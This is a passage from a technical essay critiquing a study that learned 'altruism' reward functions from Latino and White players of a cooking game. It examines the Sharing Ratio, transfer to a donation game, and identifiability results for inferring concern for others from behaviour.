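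Oliveira and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. One possibility is that some players shared many onions but delivered no soup. Sharing per soup can't be calculated for these players, so the researchers may have left them out of the averages but kept their traces in the training data. In that case, a few very generous players could have strongly influenced the agents. The researchers also don't say how many of the 476 sharing traces came from each group.

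The researchers made four training sets by sorting the same traces in two ways. Sorting by where the onion ended up gave one set with only sharing and another with only cooking. As reference points, they trained a "fully altruistic" agent on the first and a "non-altruistic" agent on the second. Sorting by the participant's background gave the Latino and White sets.

At each moment in a trace, 18 numbers describe the state of the game.

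| What the numbers describe | How many |
|---|---|
| Position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove | 6 |
| Direction the chef is facing | 4 |
| Place on the shortest path to the stove while carrying an onion | 4 |
| Whether there is an onion on the bridge | 1 |
| Whether there are onions in the pot | 1 |
| Whether the agent has an onion | 1 |
| Whether the other player has an onion | 1 |

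These numbers don't include whether the other player has called for help, either player's score, or the time remaining. The reward function therefore cannot distinguish an onion given in answer to a call from one given unasked, or help for a losing player from help for a winning one. The numbers also leave out how far the other player has to walk, so it is hard to see how the method could implicitly capture the fairness of helping someone in a worse kitchen, as the researchers suggested it might.

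### The training loop

The learning method comes from Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It applies the visit-matching idea of Ziebart and colleagues to a neural network that computes the reward. In the cooking study, the network takes in the 18 numbers, passes them through a layer of 200 units and produces a single number, the reward for that state. It has about 4,000 adjustable weights. Training works as follows:

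1. The program sets the network's weights to starting values, so the first reward function is arbitrary.
2. A reinforcement learning method called Proximal Policy Optimization searches for a policy that earns as much of this reward as possible. The simulated agent starts in the left kitchen and has to choose between taking an onion to the bridge and taking it to its own pot.
3. The program calculates how often an agent following that policy would be in each state.
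4. It subtracts these numbers from how often the human players were in each state.
5. It sends the differences back through the network to adjust the weights, then returns to step 2.

The network calculates rewards from features, so correcting the reward for one state also changes it for other states with similar features. If the program raises the reward for standing beside the bridge with an onion, it will probably also raise the reward for standing one square further away with one. For the same reason, the finished reward function can produce a number for a kitchen with a different layout.

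The researchers evaluated the result by measuring the average squared difference between the agent's paths and the participants' paths. They don't report how large this difference was, or whether they kept any traces out of training for testing.

### What the Sharing Ratio measures

The main evidence that the agents learned different degrees of altruism is a measure called the Sharing Ratio. It takes paths on which someone shared an onion and paths on which someone cooked with it, and compares how much reward the learned function assigns to each kind:

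$$\text{Sharing Ratio} = \frac{\text{ART}_S}{\text{ART}_C}, \qquad \text{ART}(\tau, r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\text{norm}(r(t))$$

Here τ is a path with *n* steps, *r*(*t*) is the reward at step *t*, and "norm" rescales the rewards to run from 0 to 1. ART is the average rescaled reward per step, *S* stands for sharing, and *C* stands for cooking. A higher ratio means the reward function gives sharing more reward relative to cooking.

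As expected, the non-altruistic agent had the lowest ratio, followed by the agent trained on White participants' data, the agent trained on Latino participants' data and the fully altruistic agent. Even the non-altruistic agent had a ratio above zero, because sharing and cooking paths have some rewarded features in common, such as carrying an onion.

In describing this result, the University of Washington press release says the agent trained on Latino data gave away "more onions than the other agent", but the Sharing Ratio doesn't count onions and the paper reports no such count. A higher ratio also doesn't necessarily mean more sharing. Suppose a sharing path takes four steps with an average reward of 0.45, and a cooking path takes three steps with an average of 0.5. The ratio is 0.9, which seems to favour cooking, but the total reward is 1.8 for sharing and 1.5 for cooking, so an agent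 that maximises its total would share.

A supplement shows only two examples of the agents playing. In one, the agent trained on Latino participants' data puts an onion on the bridge, and in the other, the agent trained on White participants' data takes an onion to its own pot. Each agent presumably does both at times, so one example of each is little evidence of how often. To show that the agents reproduce human behaviour, the researchers could have let each one play several hundred rounds and compared its rate of sharing with that of the people it learned from (0.24 and 0.14 onions per soup, respectively).

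It's also unclear how stable the order of the four agents is. The researchers describe training one reward function for each dataset, and neural networks trained on the same data can differ because of their random starting weights. The two reference agents were almost certain to rank first and last. If the other two differed only by chance, they would still have ranked in the predicted order half the time. Training each agent 20 times, on different random samples of the participants, would show whether the difference is larger than the variation between runs. The later tests in new kitchens and in a donation task reuse rewards from the same training, so they can't show whether the order would hold after retraining.

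### The learned reward values

Oliveira and colleagues also looked at which features of the game the learned functions rewarded. Both the Latino and White functions gave a high reward for onions in the agent's own pot, which fits the aim of the game. The Latino function gave a higher reward than the White function for an onion on the bridge. It also gave a higher reward for the other player having an onion (0.27 compared with 0.08, with the reward for onions in the agent's own pot set to 1).

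These numbers don't closely match how people played, although they look like altruism weights, as if one agent counted the other player's interests at 27% of its own and the second agent counted them at 8%. Latino participants shared about 1.7 times as many onions per soup as White participants, but the value learned from their play is more than three times as high. Some mismatch is normal, because behaviour doesn't change in proportion to reward. The researchers also don't explain how they reduced a network with thousands of weights to one number per feature, so it's hard to know how much the exact values mean.

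Another problem is that each sharing trace ends when the participant puts the onion on the bridge, before the other player, a bot, can pick it up. No trace therefore shows the bot receiving an onion the participant gave it in that trace. Any onion the bot has during a trace must be one it fetched from its own store or picked up from the bridge earlier.

The feature could still have gained a higher value from the Latino data without participants wanting the bot to have an onion. If Latino participants shared more, the bot would more often have been carrying one of their earlier onions while they handled the next. The visit-matching rule would then raise the reward for "other player has onion" because this state was more common in the recordings. The value could equally reflect an unrelated difference in timing, such as how quickly participants moved.

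### Is the agent just an average?

One could object that each agent has only absorbed an average. Latino participants shared more, so the reward function an agent learned from their data gives more weight to sharing. Oliveira's team accepts that ordinary imitation would also produce an agent that reproduces each group's average behaviour, similar to their main Sharing Ratio result. They reply that a reward function is more useful than a copied policy because people can inspect it and an agent can reuse it in other situations.

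The inspection argument has some merit, because a designer can look at 18 named inputs and see that the reward for "onion on bridge" is higher in one function than in another. That would be difficult with a network that only outputs actions. The researchers suggest that administrators could check these values regularly as a system continues to learn. But a clear label can easily mislead. An administrator who saw 0.27 beside "other player has onion" might conclude that the agent cares whether the other player gets fed, even though the training data never showed sharing having that effect.

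Reuse matters because the researchers want agents to learn more than how to behave in one kitchen. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, argued that an AI agent should acquire the "moral, ethical, and cultural codes" of the community it works in. The published paper includes two tests of whether an agent can reuse a reward learned from handing over onions, one in new kitchen layouts and one in a donation task.

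The reply doesn't deal with another kind of averaging, in which one reward function stands for everyone in a group. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show what this can hide. They analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games, in which each player decides how much money to put into a common pot. The game increases the pot and divides it equally, so contributions help the group but cost the person who makes them.

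Hausladen and colleagues sorted players by how their contributions rose and fell over time, then used inverse reinforcement learning on each type instead of fitting one reward function to everybody. Their model allowed players to switch between cooperative and selfish intentions. Some players cooperated persistently and others contributed little or nothing. Another 21.4% were "Switchers", who often changed between the two intentions. Earlier studies had tended to put players who fitted no standard type into categories such as "confused" or "other".

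The spread of scores in the cooking game suggests that its players were similarly varied. Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If half of them had shared 0.48 onions per soup and the other half none, the average would have been the same, but the standard deviation would have been smaller, at 0.24. An agent trained on all their traces together learns a single reward function, and treats differences between generous and selfish players as random variation in the choices of one moderately generous cook.

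## Does the learned altruism carry over to a new task?

Oliveira and colleagues tested transfer by applying the reward functions from the original kitchen to six rearranged kitchens, then to a game about giving away money. I-LABS wrote that the AI "was able to apply that value to a novel scenario".

### Six rearranged kitchens

Oliveira and colleagues changed how far the player had to walk to share an onion by moving the player's starting position, the onion store and the counters. In layouts 1 to 3, sharing took fewer steps than cooking. In layouts 4 and 6 it took more, and in layout 5 it took about the same number. The researchers did not train the reward functions any further.

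In all six layouts, the function learned from Latino participants had a higher Sharing Ratio than the one learned from White participants. Both functions had relatively high ratios in layouts 1 to 3, where sharing was the shorter job. The agents seem to have learned to help more when helping is easy, as many people would.

But the measure could produce this pattern by itself. The Sharing Ratio uses the average reward per step, so if the last step scores higher than the others, a longer walk lowers the average. For example, if each walking step scores 0.4 and putting the onion on the bridge scores 1, a three-step delivery averages (0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/3 = 0.6, and a six-step delivery averages (5 × 0.4 + 1)/6 = 0.5. The ratio falls even though the reward function doesn't include effort.

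The consistent order is also weaker evidence than six independent successes would be, because the researchers used the same two reward functions in every kitchen. One of them gives more reward for an onion on the bridge, wherever the bridge is, so the six results are not independent. If they were, and each kitchen were a fair coin toss between the two agents, the agent trained on Latino data would win all six only once in 64 tries.

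Two comparisons would have made the test more informative. No participants played in the rearranged kitchens, so we don't know how much people would have shared there. The researchers also didn't test a cloned agent in the new layouts, although their main argument for inverse reinforcement learning is that a reward function generalises better than copied behaviour. A cloned agent that received the same 18 numbers, including its position relative to the bridge and the stove, might also have adapted to a moved bridge.

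### Keep or Donate

In "Keep or Donate", the AI agent chooses at each of 100 steps whether to keep its money or donate 1 unit. It starts with 5 units, and another agent starts with 2. At each step, both agents also pay expenses, which for each of them are 1 unit (with probability 0.8) or 2 units (with probability 0.2). Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the AI agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the other agent receives 2. The program picks the interval and the AI agent's salary at random.

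Expenses average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 units a step. The other agent earns 0.25 a step and is almost always about to run out. The AI agent earns an average of 10 units every 8 steps, or 1.25 a step. That barely covers its expenses, so it may later need a unit it gives away now.

Oliveira and colleagues gave each agent a reward of 1 for every step on which it had money, and a second reward, from 0 to 1, for every step on which the other agent had money. The second reward was 0.08 for the agent trained on White participants' data and 0.27 for the one trained on Latino participants' data, both values taken from the cooking game. It was 0 for the non-altruistic agent and 1 for the fully altruistic agent, which were included for reference. Each agent also received a penalty of −1 whenever its balance went to zero.

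Each agent carried over a reward from the kitchen but not a way of behaving, so it then had to learn how to play. It did this over 100,000 practice games using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation.

The agent with the Latino value donated more often than the agent with the White value. Both tended to donate more when they had plenty of money and the other agent had run out. The agent with the Latino value still donated more often when the researchers doubled the length of the game, and when they changed the probability of a 2-unit expense to 0.1 or 0.3.

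### What a donated unit is worth

A rough calculation shows why the agents behaved this way. One donated unit covers the other agent's expenses for about 0.83 steps (1/1.2). If the other agent would otherwise have been broke, the donation is worth 0.83 × 0.08 = 0.07 points to the agent with the White value and 0.83 × 0.27 = 0.22 points to the agent with the Latino value.

The cost depends on whether the donor will later run out for want of that unit. If it does, it spends about 0.83 extra steps with no money. On each of those steps it misses the 1 point for having money and, if the penalty applies at every step spent at zero, loses another point. The total loss is about 1.67 points. Writing *p* for the chance that the donor will need the unit and λ for the value it places on the other agent's having money, donating pays when

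$$0.83\,\lambda > 1.67\,p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \lambda/2$$

| Agent | λ | Worth of one donated unit | Donates if its chance of needing the unit is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-altruistic | 0 | 0 | never gains by donating |
| White data | 0.08 | 0.07 | 4% |
| Latino data | 0.27 | 0.22 | 13.5% |
| Fully altruistic | 1 | 0.83 | 50% |

If the penalty applies only once, at the moment the money runs out, the cut-offs move but their order does not.

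The calculation also explains why the agents seemed to respond to need. They could see only the two balances, not the time until the next payday, so a large balance was their only sign that they could spare a unit. A donor can usually wait while the other agent still has money, and waiting protects the donor. It is therefore a good strategy for any agent with a positive λ to give mainly when the other agent has run out.

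This flexibility is an advantage of learning a reward. No cook demonstrated waiting to give until somebody had no money, and a cloned cooking policy has no "donate" action. Once the agents placed a value on the other agent having money, they used Q-learning to learn when to give.

The penalty also makes the "fully altruistic" agent less altruistic than its name suggests, because it appears to apply only to the agent's own balance. If it applies at every step, the agent scores a step of its own poverty as 2 points worse than a step with money, but a step of the other agent's poverty as 1 point worse. The researchers chose the size of the penalty, so how much the agents gave depends partly on a number that wasn't learned from the participants.

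### Why the order could not reverse

Once the researchers had entered 0.08 and 0.27, it was almost certain that the second agent would not come out as less helpful. Let *S* be the total reward an agent expects for itself, including penalties, and let *O* be the number of steps on which it expects the other agent to have money. Each agent looks for the policy with the highest *S* + λ*O*. Call the results *S*₁ and *O*₁ for the best policy at λ = 0.08, and *S*₂ and *O*₂ for the best policy at λ = 0.27. Since each policy is the best one for its own λ,

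$$S_1 + 0.08\,O_1 \ge S_2 + 0.08\,O_2$$

$$S_2 + 0.27\,O_2 \ge S_1 + 0.27\,O_1$$

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives 0.19(*O*₂ − *O*₁) ≥ 0, so *O*₂ is at least as large as *O*₁. The agent with the higher λ therefore keeps the other agent supplied with money for at least as long as the agent with the lower λ does.

As expected, the order stayed the same when the researchers varied the expenses, the salaries and the length of the game, because the proof doesn't depend on any of them. The agents could have tied if donating had been too costly for both, and Q-learning could have failed to find the best policies. Apart from those two cases, the order was guaranteed, and it would have been the same if someone had entered 0.08 and 0.27 by hand instead of having the agents learn them from watching the cooks.

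### Turning onions into money

Oliveira and colleagues linked the two games by hand, so the agents did not work out for themselves that an onion in one game is like money in another. The researchers replaced "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" with "I have the resource". They warn that hand-made features can introduce bias, and suggest that future research explore learning such features from many tasks.

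Other links would have been just as reasonable. An onion in the pot is one the cook has already used, so "agent has onion" looks like a closer match for having money in hand. The researchers also left out "onion on bridge", the feature closest to the act of giving. If they had turned it into a reward for donating, the agents might have given money to someone who didn't need it. The kitchen data can't show which links are right, and the agents' behaviour in the new game depends on which ones are chosen.

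The translation also changed what 0.27 meant, from a reward for where an onion was in the kitchen to the value of keeping someone out of poverty in the money game. The test shows that an agent can reuse a learned reward in a new game once a person has decided what the two games have in common. That decision is a large part of what we ordinarily mean by applying a value to a new situation.

The word "resource" may also be too broad. Archambault, Kalenscher and De Laat (2019) studied how Maasai herders in Kenya shared different resources, including six in-kind ones. How much they shared depended on the kind of resource and how socially close the recipient was. Someone who is generous with one thing may be careful with another, and a single value for "the resource" can't represent that difference.

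### Does people's generosity carry over?

No people played Keep or Donate, so nobody knows whether Latino participants would have donated more than White participants. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this and say that if people's donations did not match the agents' predictions, the AI would be "culturally misaligned". They suggest that one narrow game may not capture enough of a culture's values.

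Their example is a study of the trust game. One player sends money to a second player, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. Cronk (2007), in *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game*, analysed fifty games that Maasai men played in Kenya. In half of them, the experimenter said, "This is an osotua game." Osotua is the Maasai word for a gift-giving relationship based on obligation, need, respect and restraint. Both players sent less in these games, and the first players expected less back. An agent trained on the unframed games would have predicted too much giving in the framed ones, although the rules and the culture were the same.

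Other research suggests that people are only partly consistent across tasks. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017) studied more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, and found that those who cooperated more in one economic game tended to cooperate more in others. *Cooperation in public goods games predicts behaviour in incentive-matched binary dilemmas* compared two tasks with matching incentives. People's average cooperation in one task predicted their average in the other, but in 28% of responses they clearly reversed their preference between the tasks.

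Games are much worse at predicting behaviour outside the laboratory. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, had 363 people play seven games about sharing, trust and cooperation. On another day, as participants left the laboratory with £30 in cash, a research assistant made one of five requests: to help carry boxes, lend a phone, or donate to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself. Of the 48 correlations between decisions in different games, 32 were statistically significant, compared with only one of the 48 between the games and behaviour outside, which is fewer than the two or three expected by chance.

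That result is better evidence against a strong link than against a weak one. Each request had only 44 to 73 usable responses, and with 60 people a correlation usually has to be above about 0.25 to reach significance. Pooling studies makes weak links easier to detect. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which the average correlation between games and field behaviour was 0.14, which means that one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other.

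Wang and Navarro-Martinez then tried to raise the correlation by making a game more like the situation it was supposed to predict. They ran three experiments with 440 people, who later met a charity collector in a university square. In the standard game, participants split €5 from the experimenter with another participant, and the amount they gave had a correlation of 0.21 with what they gave the collector. Replacing the other participant with a charity did not raise the correlation. When people also had to earn the €5 first, it rose to about 0.58, and when they handed their donation to a collector at the laboratory door, it reached 0.65. By then, the game was nearly the same as the situation in the square. None of the changes improved the game's prediction of who would look into volunteering.

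The players in the cooking game gave up points that had no cash value. The experiments with earned money suggest that how people treat money they were given is a poor guide to how they treat money they worked for. A value learned from watching players use free onions may therefore be little help in predicting what the same people would do with their wages.

Still, each agent stands for a group, and a group's average could carry over even if individuals are inconsistent, because their variations partly cancel out. *Cooperation in Context* (Gerkey, 2013) offers some support for this. In Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, people who fish and herd in collectives dating from the Soviet era cooperated far more in a public goods game than people elsewhere. Gerkey attributes this to the importance of cooperation in their daily lives. But when Gerkey described the game in terms of the collectives,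 the relationship between what people gave and what they expected others to give changed. So a group's average may carry over even though the reasoning behind it changes with the setting.

### A test that could fail

Economists who study games have also faced the problem of hand-made analogies. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, point out that researchers can find an analogy after a game predicts some behaviour, or say the game was never meant to predict it if it fails. They counted 46 real-world settings linked to such games in 52 papers from leading journals. Their remedy is to establish what experts expect each game to predict before looking for a correlation.

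Researchers could do the same with Keep or Donate. Before collecting data, they would publish the link between onions and money and the fraction of steps on which each agent donates. Latino and White participants would then play the game for real money. The agents would fail if the groups gave equally or in the opposite order. They would also fail if their predictions were further from people's behaviour than a guess that both groups donate at the overall average rate.

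A study of whether the learned altruism carries over to a new task might need many people. The gap between the groups in the cooking game was about 0.4 standard deviations. If all of it carried over, about 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If the gap shrank to a fifth of that size, the study would need about 2,450 people per group for the same chance.

A different kitchen could test the agents without any hand-made link. Suppose both players take onions from one store that refills slowly, and the bridge is still there but can't be used. The left player can then help only by leaving onions for the other player. All 18 inputs keep their meaning, so the researchers could use the learned reward functions unchanged. If the agent trained on Latino data has learned to value the other player having onions, it should leave more of them than the agent trained on White data.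 If it has mostly learned to value onions on the bridge, it will have no reason to leave any for the other player.

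## Can concern for others be recovered from behaviour?

In the recordings from the cooking game, players shared 16.1% of the onions they picked up. That percentage is consistent with a player who wishes the other well, but also with one who wishes the other harm. A small calculation illustrates why, using invented numbers rather than estimates for the people who played.

Suppose sharing costs a player one point and brings the other player one point. A player with altruism weight λ then values sharing λ − 1 points above keeping. The softmax rule turns this difference into a probability, but its simplest form leaves out the player's choice precision, written β, which measures how reliably someone picks the option they value more. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and at high values of β the player almost always picks the better option. With β included, the log-odds of sharing (the natural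 logarithm of the odds) are

$$\beta(\lambda - 1) = \ln\frac{0.161}{0.839} = -1.65$$

This is one equation with two unknowns, β and λ, so two players with different values of β and λ can both share 16.1% of the time. A player with β = 1 and λ = −0.65 is spiteful enough to give up half a point to take a whole point from the other player. One with β = 3 and λ = +0.45 shares at the same rate but values the other player's points almost half as much as their own.

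Recording more rounds in the same kitchen would make the 16.1% estimate more precise, but no amount of such data could single out one value of λ, so λ is not identifiable here. Still, if β is positive, the percentage implies that λ is below 1, which means the player cares less about the other's points than about their own.

It's also unclear what β measures. Choices that look random may be slips, but Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually treat them as depending on something the observer can't see. A cook who keeps an onion because the round is about to end hasn't made a mistake, but it would look like one to an observer without a clock, such as the agents in the cooking-game study.

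### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

This kind of ambiguity has been part of inverse reinforcement learning since it began. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) starts by characterising all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes a useless function that gives every action a reward of zero. Every policy is optimal under that function, so it fits any behaviour.

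Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward changes none of the best choices, and it leaves λ alone because λ is a ratio. A less obvious kind comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give each state *s* any number φ(*s*), its "potential", and add the following to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

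Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to the same reward now. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses that gain when it leaves, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other addition can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the proof to cases where the designer has certain kinds of extra knowledge.

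In the kitchen, let the potential be 2 whenever the other player holds an onion and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1. The cook then earns 2 points when the other player gets an onion and loses 2 when that onion goes into the pot or the round ends. These additions cancel over a whole round, so a perfectly selfish cook behaves exactly as before. But the reward function now gives 2 points for "other player gets an onion", which looks like generosity. Oliveira and colleagues' network attaches rewards to states, not to moves between them, so it could express few changes of this kind. A more flexible reward function would offer less protection against them.

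### Watching the same person at different prices

The two cooks in the opening example behave identically only when sharing costs one point. If it costs *c* points and still brings the other player one, the log-odds of sharing are β(λ − *c*), and the cooks come apart:

| Cost of sharing | Spiteful cook (β = 1, λ = −0.65) | Altruistic cook (β = 3, λ = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 46% |
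| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 7% | 1% |

The log-odds of sharing form a straight line when plotted against its cost. The line's steepness gives β, and its height where sharing is free gives β times λ, so the observer can calculate both β and λ from how often a person shares at two different costs. To tell whether λ is positive, the observer needs only the choices made when sharing is free. Anyone who shares more than half the time in that case has a positive λ, whatever their precision.

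*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves generally that, if demonstrators' choices are partly random, an observer can resolve the ambiguity about their reward by seeing behaviour driven by the same reward under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) gives a general framework for explaining why combining behaviour from several tasks helps.

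The extra walking needed to share varied little in Round 1 of the cooking game, because everyone used the same layout. Having people play in the six rearranged kitchens would have made λ much easier to estimate, provided that a walk twice as long feels twice as burdensome. If players hardly mind the first few steps and resent the later ones, the burden doesn't grow in proportion to distance, and the observer needs to see choices at more distances or have a theory of how people feel about walking.

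### Separating goals from mistakes

The calculations so far have treated people's mistakes as random. Suppose instead that a cook would gladly share whenever the other player asks, but notices only 16.1% of the requests. When sharing loses the cook one point, an observer can't tell this cook from the other two. Varying the number of points lost would help, because the inattentive cook would keep sharing at about the same rate. But the observer would need to have thought of inattention and be able to rule out that cooks notice fewer requests when they are busy.

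Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the observer assumes nothing about how people make mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a "planner" *p*, which converts the reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The observer sees only the result:

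$$p(R) = \pi$$

Even if the observer already knows the policy π and the environment perfectly, and so has nothing left to learn by watching, every reward function fits the behaviour. This is because any reward function *R* can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. The consequences could be serious if an agent acts on the wrong reward. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that, whatever the agent does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

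Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. They find that several absurd accounts of a person are close to the simplest available:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Follows the observed policy regardless |
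| To do whatever the observed policy prescribes | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid whatever the observed policy prescribes | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

They also show that any sensible account has a reversed version that is about equally simple, in which every reward changes sign and the person acts against their own goals. The reversed version of the spiteful cook wants to lose points and wants the other player to gain them, but it always leans towards the option it wants less, so it also shares 16.1% of the time.

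Armstrong and Mindermann offer the last step, that a sensible account is more complicated than the absurd ones, only as a conjecture. Their main argument is that a sensible account must describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the participants' behaviour has to specify how strong the bias is for each product and which part of the price reflects what they actually wanted.

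This doesn't establish the conjecture. A sensible account of people's goals and biases may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate what they do, since those goals and biases presumably produce the behaviour. The argument may also prove too much, since a similar one could be made about physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions. One could always propose an empty starting point plus a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide in physics.

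*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, compares inferring preferences with choosing between physical theories. If two physical theories make identical predictions, a physicist can use either. Similarly, an AI system that only has to predict people can use any account of their goals that predicts their behaviour equally well. But an agent that adopts the inferred reward and pursues it without the slips will act differently depending on which reward it inferred. With λ = 0.45, it shares whenever the other player gains more than about 2.2 times what it gives up by sharing. With λ = −0.65, it never shares, and it will give up some of its own payoff to reduce the other player's.

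Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about goals and rationality that can't be learned from observation alone. They think people must share many of these, because we often agree about one another's motives. Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the reversed cook, but it doesn't distinguish the spiteful cook from the altruistic one, because both do better than chance.

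Some of these assumptions also vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A designer who wants an agent to learn one community's values would therefore have to choose whose assumptions about what counts as a mistake to build into the agent.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

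Participants in the cooking game had barely practised, so many of them were probably still learning to play. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) works out what an observer can infer from people who are still learning, which depends on how they learn.

Suppose the observer knows only that the learner's average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then find out which action the learner prefers, but not by how much. The proof uses a learner who always takes the same action, such as a cook in the kitchen who never shares. The cook might hate sharing or might not care either way, and watching for longer won't show which.

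The observer can recover more from a learner who makes revealing mistakes. In their other model, the learner follows the softmax rule with a known β, and the learner's estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. If *p*(*a*) is the fraction of the time the learner has taken action *a*, and there are |*A*| actions, the observer's estimate of its reward is

$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p(a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'} \log p(a')\Big) + \text{constant}$$

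With two actions, the difference between their estimated rewards is the log-odds divided by β, as it was for the two cooks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this estimate shrinks to zero as the record grows, if the learner improves fast enough. The guarantee weakens when one of the actions is rare, because a small error in a small probability changes its logarithm a lot.

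On a short record, early mistakes can considerably distort the estimate of λ. For example, a cook with β = 3 might share 7.2% of the time in the first 100 choices, while still learning to use the bridge, and 25% of the time in the next 100. The overall rate of 16.1% gives λ = 0.45, while the later choices alone give λ = 0.63.

The result depends on knowing β, the missing number in the opening example. It also suggests that a flawless demonstrator can be a poor source of information. A cook who never errs and always keeps the onion when sharing it would lose them one point reveals only that λ is no higher than 1. A cook who sometimes shares gives the observer a frequency from which to estimate λ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax model is an idealisation, because it leaves out the limits on how well people can work out what each action is worth.

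### Changing the partner

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, tackle the problem by varying whom the demonstrator works with. In their model, each agent *i* has its own reward *r*ᵢ, which covers what it wants for itself, and an altruism weight λᵢ. In a group of *n* agents, it acts to maximise

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

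With two agents, λ is the same altruism weight as before. An agent with λ = 1 values the partner's reward as much as its own, and one with λ = −1 wants to harm the partner as much as it wants to benefit itself. The idea of such a scale comes from a 1966 paper by Jack Sawyer.

This λ is closer to concern for another than the 0.27 that Oliveira and colleagues found for "other player has onion", because it multiplies whatever the partner wants rather than where an onion is. But the observer now has to infer both what each person wants for themselves and how much they care about others.

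Observing someone with a second partner can separate concern for the first partner from personal preference. Suppose chef A often puts clean plates on a shared counter, and the log-odds show that A values doing so at 0.5 points. A might care about chef B, who gains a point from each plate, or might just like a tidy kitchen. Now suppose A works with chef C, who has no use for plates. If A values putting them out at only 0.3 points with C, then 0.3 of the original value comes from liking tidiness and 0.2 from concern for B, so λ, the weight A gives to B's points, is 0.2. To calculate this, the observer needs to know what B and C want, and learns that by watching how they behave with their own partners.

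Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version. With a single group, the observer can't fully recover the agents' own rewards, even if it knows every λ, because potential-based changes to the rewards don't change behaviour. But if each agent appears in two groups that are different enough, the observer can recover every λ exactly and every agent's own reward up to a constant. The precise condition is on the equations, but roughly, the partners must behave so differently that the agent's actions have different consequences in the two groups. Adding one agent to the original group is enough to form the necessary groups. For a two-player game, three agents play in all three possible pairs.

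The proof supposes that someone changes A's λ and then tries to hide the change, and it rules out each way of doing so:

- Adjusting how much A expects to earn from each situation doesn't work, because with two different groups only a uniform shift would go unnoticed.
- Adjusting what A wants doesn't work either, because hiding the change would take a different adjustment with each partner.
- Scaling the partners' rewards up or down would hide the change in A's behaviour, but it would alter the partners' own behaviour when they work with other people.

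The proof assumes that the partners want something. If a partner were indifferent to everything, A's concern for that partner would not show in A's behaviour. The proof also assumes that the observer knows β and the agents' exact policies, and that each agent responds to the others by the softmax rule.

### Estimating λ from recordings

Real recordings give only estimates of a policy, so Villin and Dimitrakakis turn to Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it as evidence comes in. Their preferred method has four steps:

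1. For each group, the program uses the recordings to draw a sample of policies the agents might be following.
2. It proposes a reward function and a λ for each agent, and a value of β.
3. It works out how softmax agents with those rewards would respond to their partners' sampled policies, and measures the gap between that response and what the agents' own sampled policies do.
4. It treats a proposal as exponentially less plausible the larger the gap, adjusts it and repeats, until it has a range of plausible values.

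An agent's reward and λ have to stay the same in every group, so seeing the agent with a second partner narrows the range of possible values. The program also averages over many values of β, so nobody has to know β beforehand.

The first test used randomly generated three-player games, with errors scaled so that random guessing would score 1. The error in λ was 0.024 when the program was given four groups and 0.352 when it was given one. A slower method, which assumes that the agents follow the softmax rule exactly, scored 0.040 with several groups and 0.059 with one. So several groups aren't always necessary, at least when the agents do follow that rule. In four-player games, the slower method was less reliable and got worse as the number of recordings grew.

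### Three bad-tempered chefs

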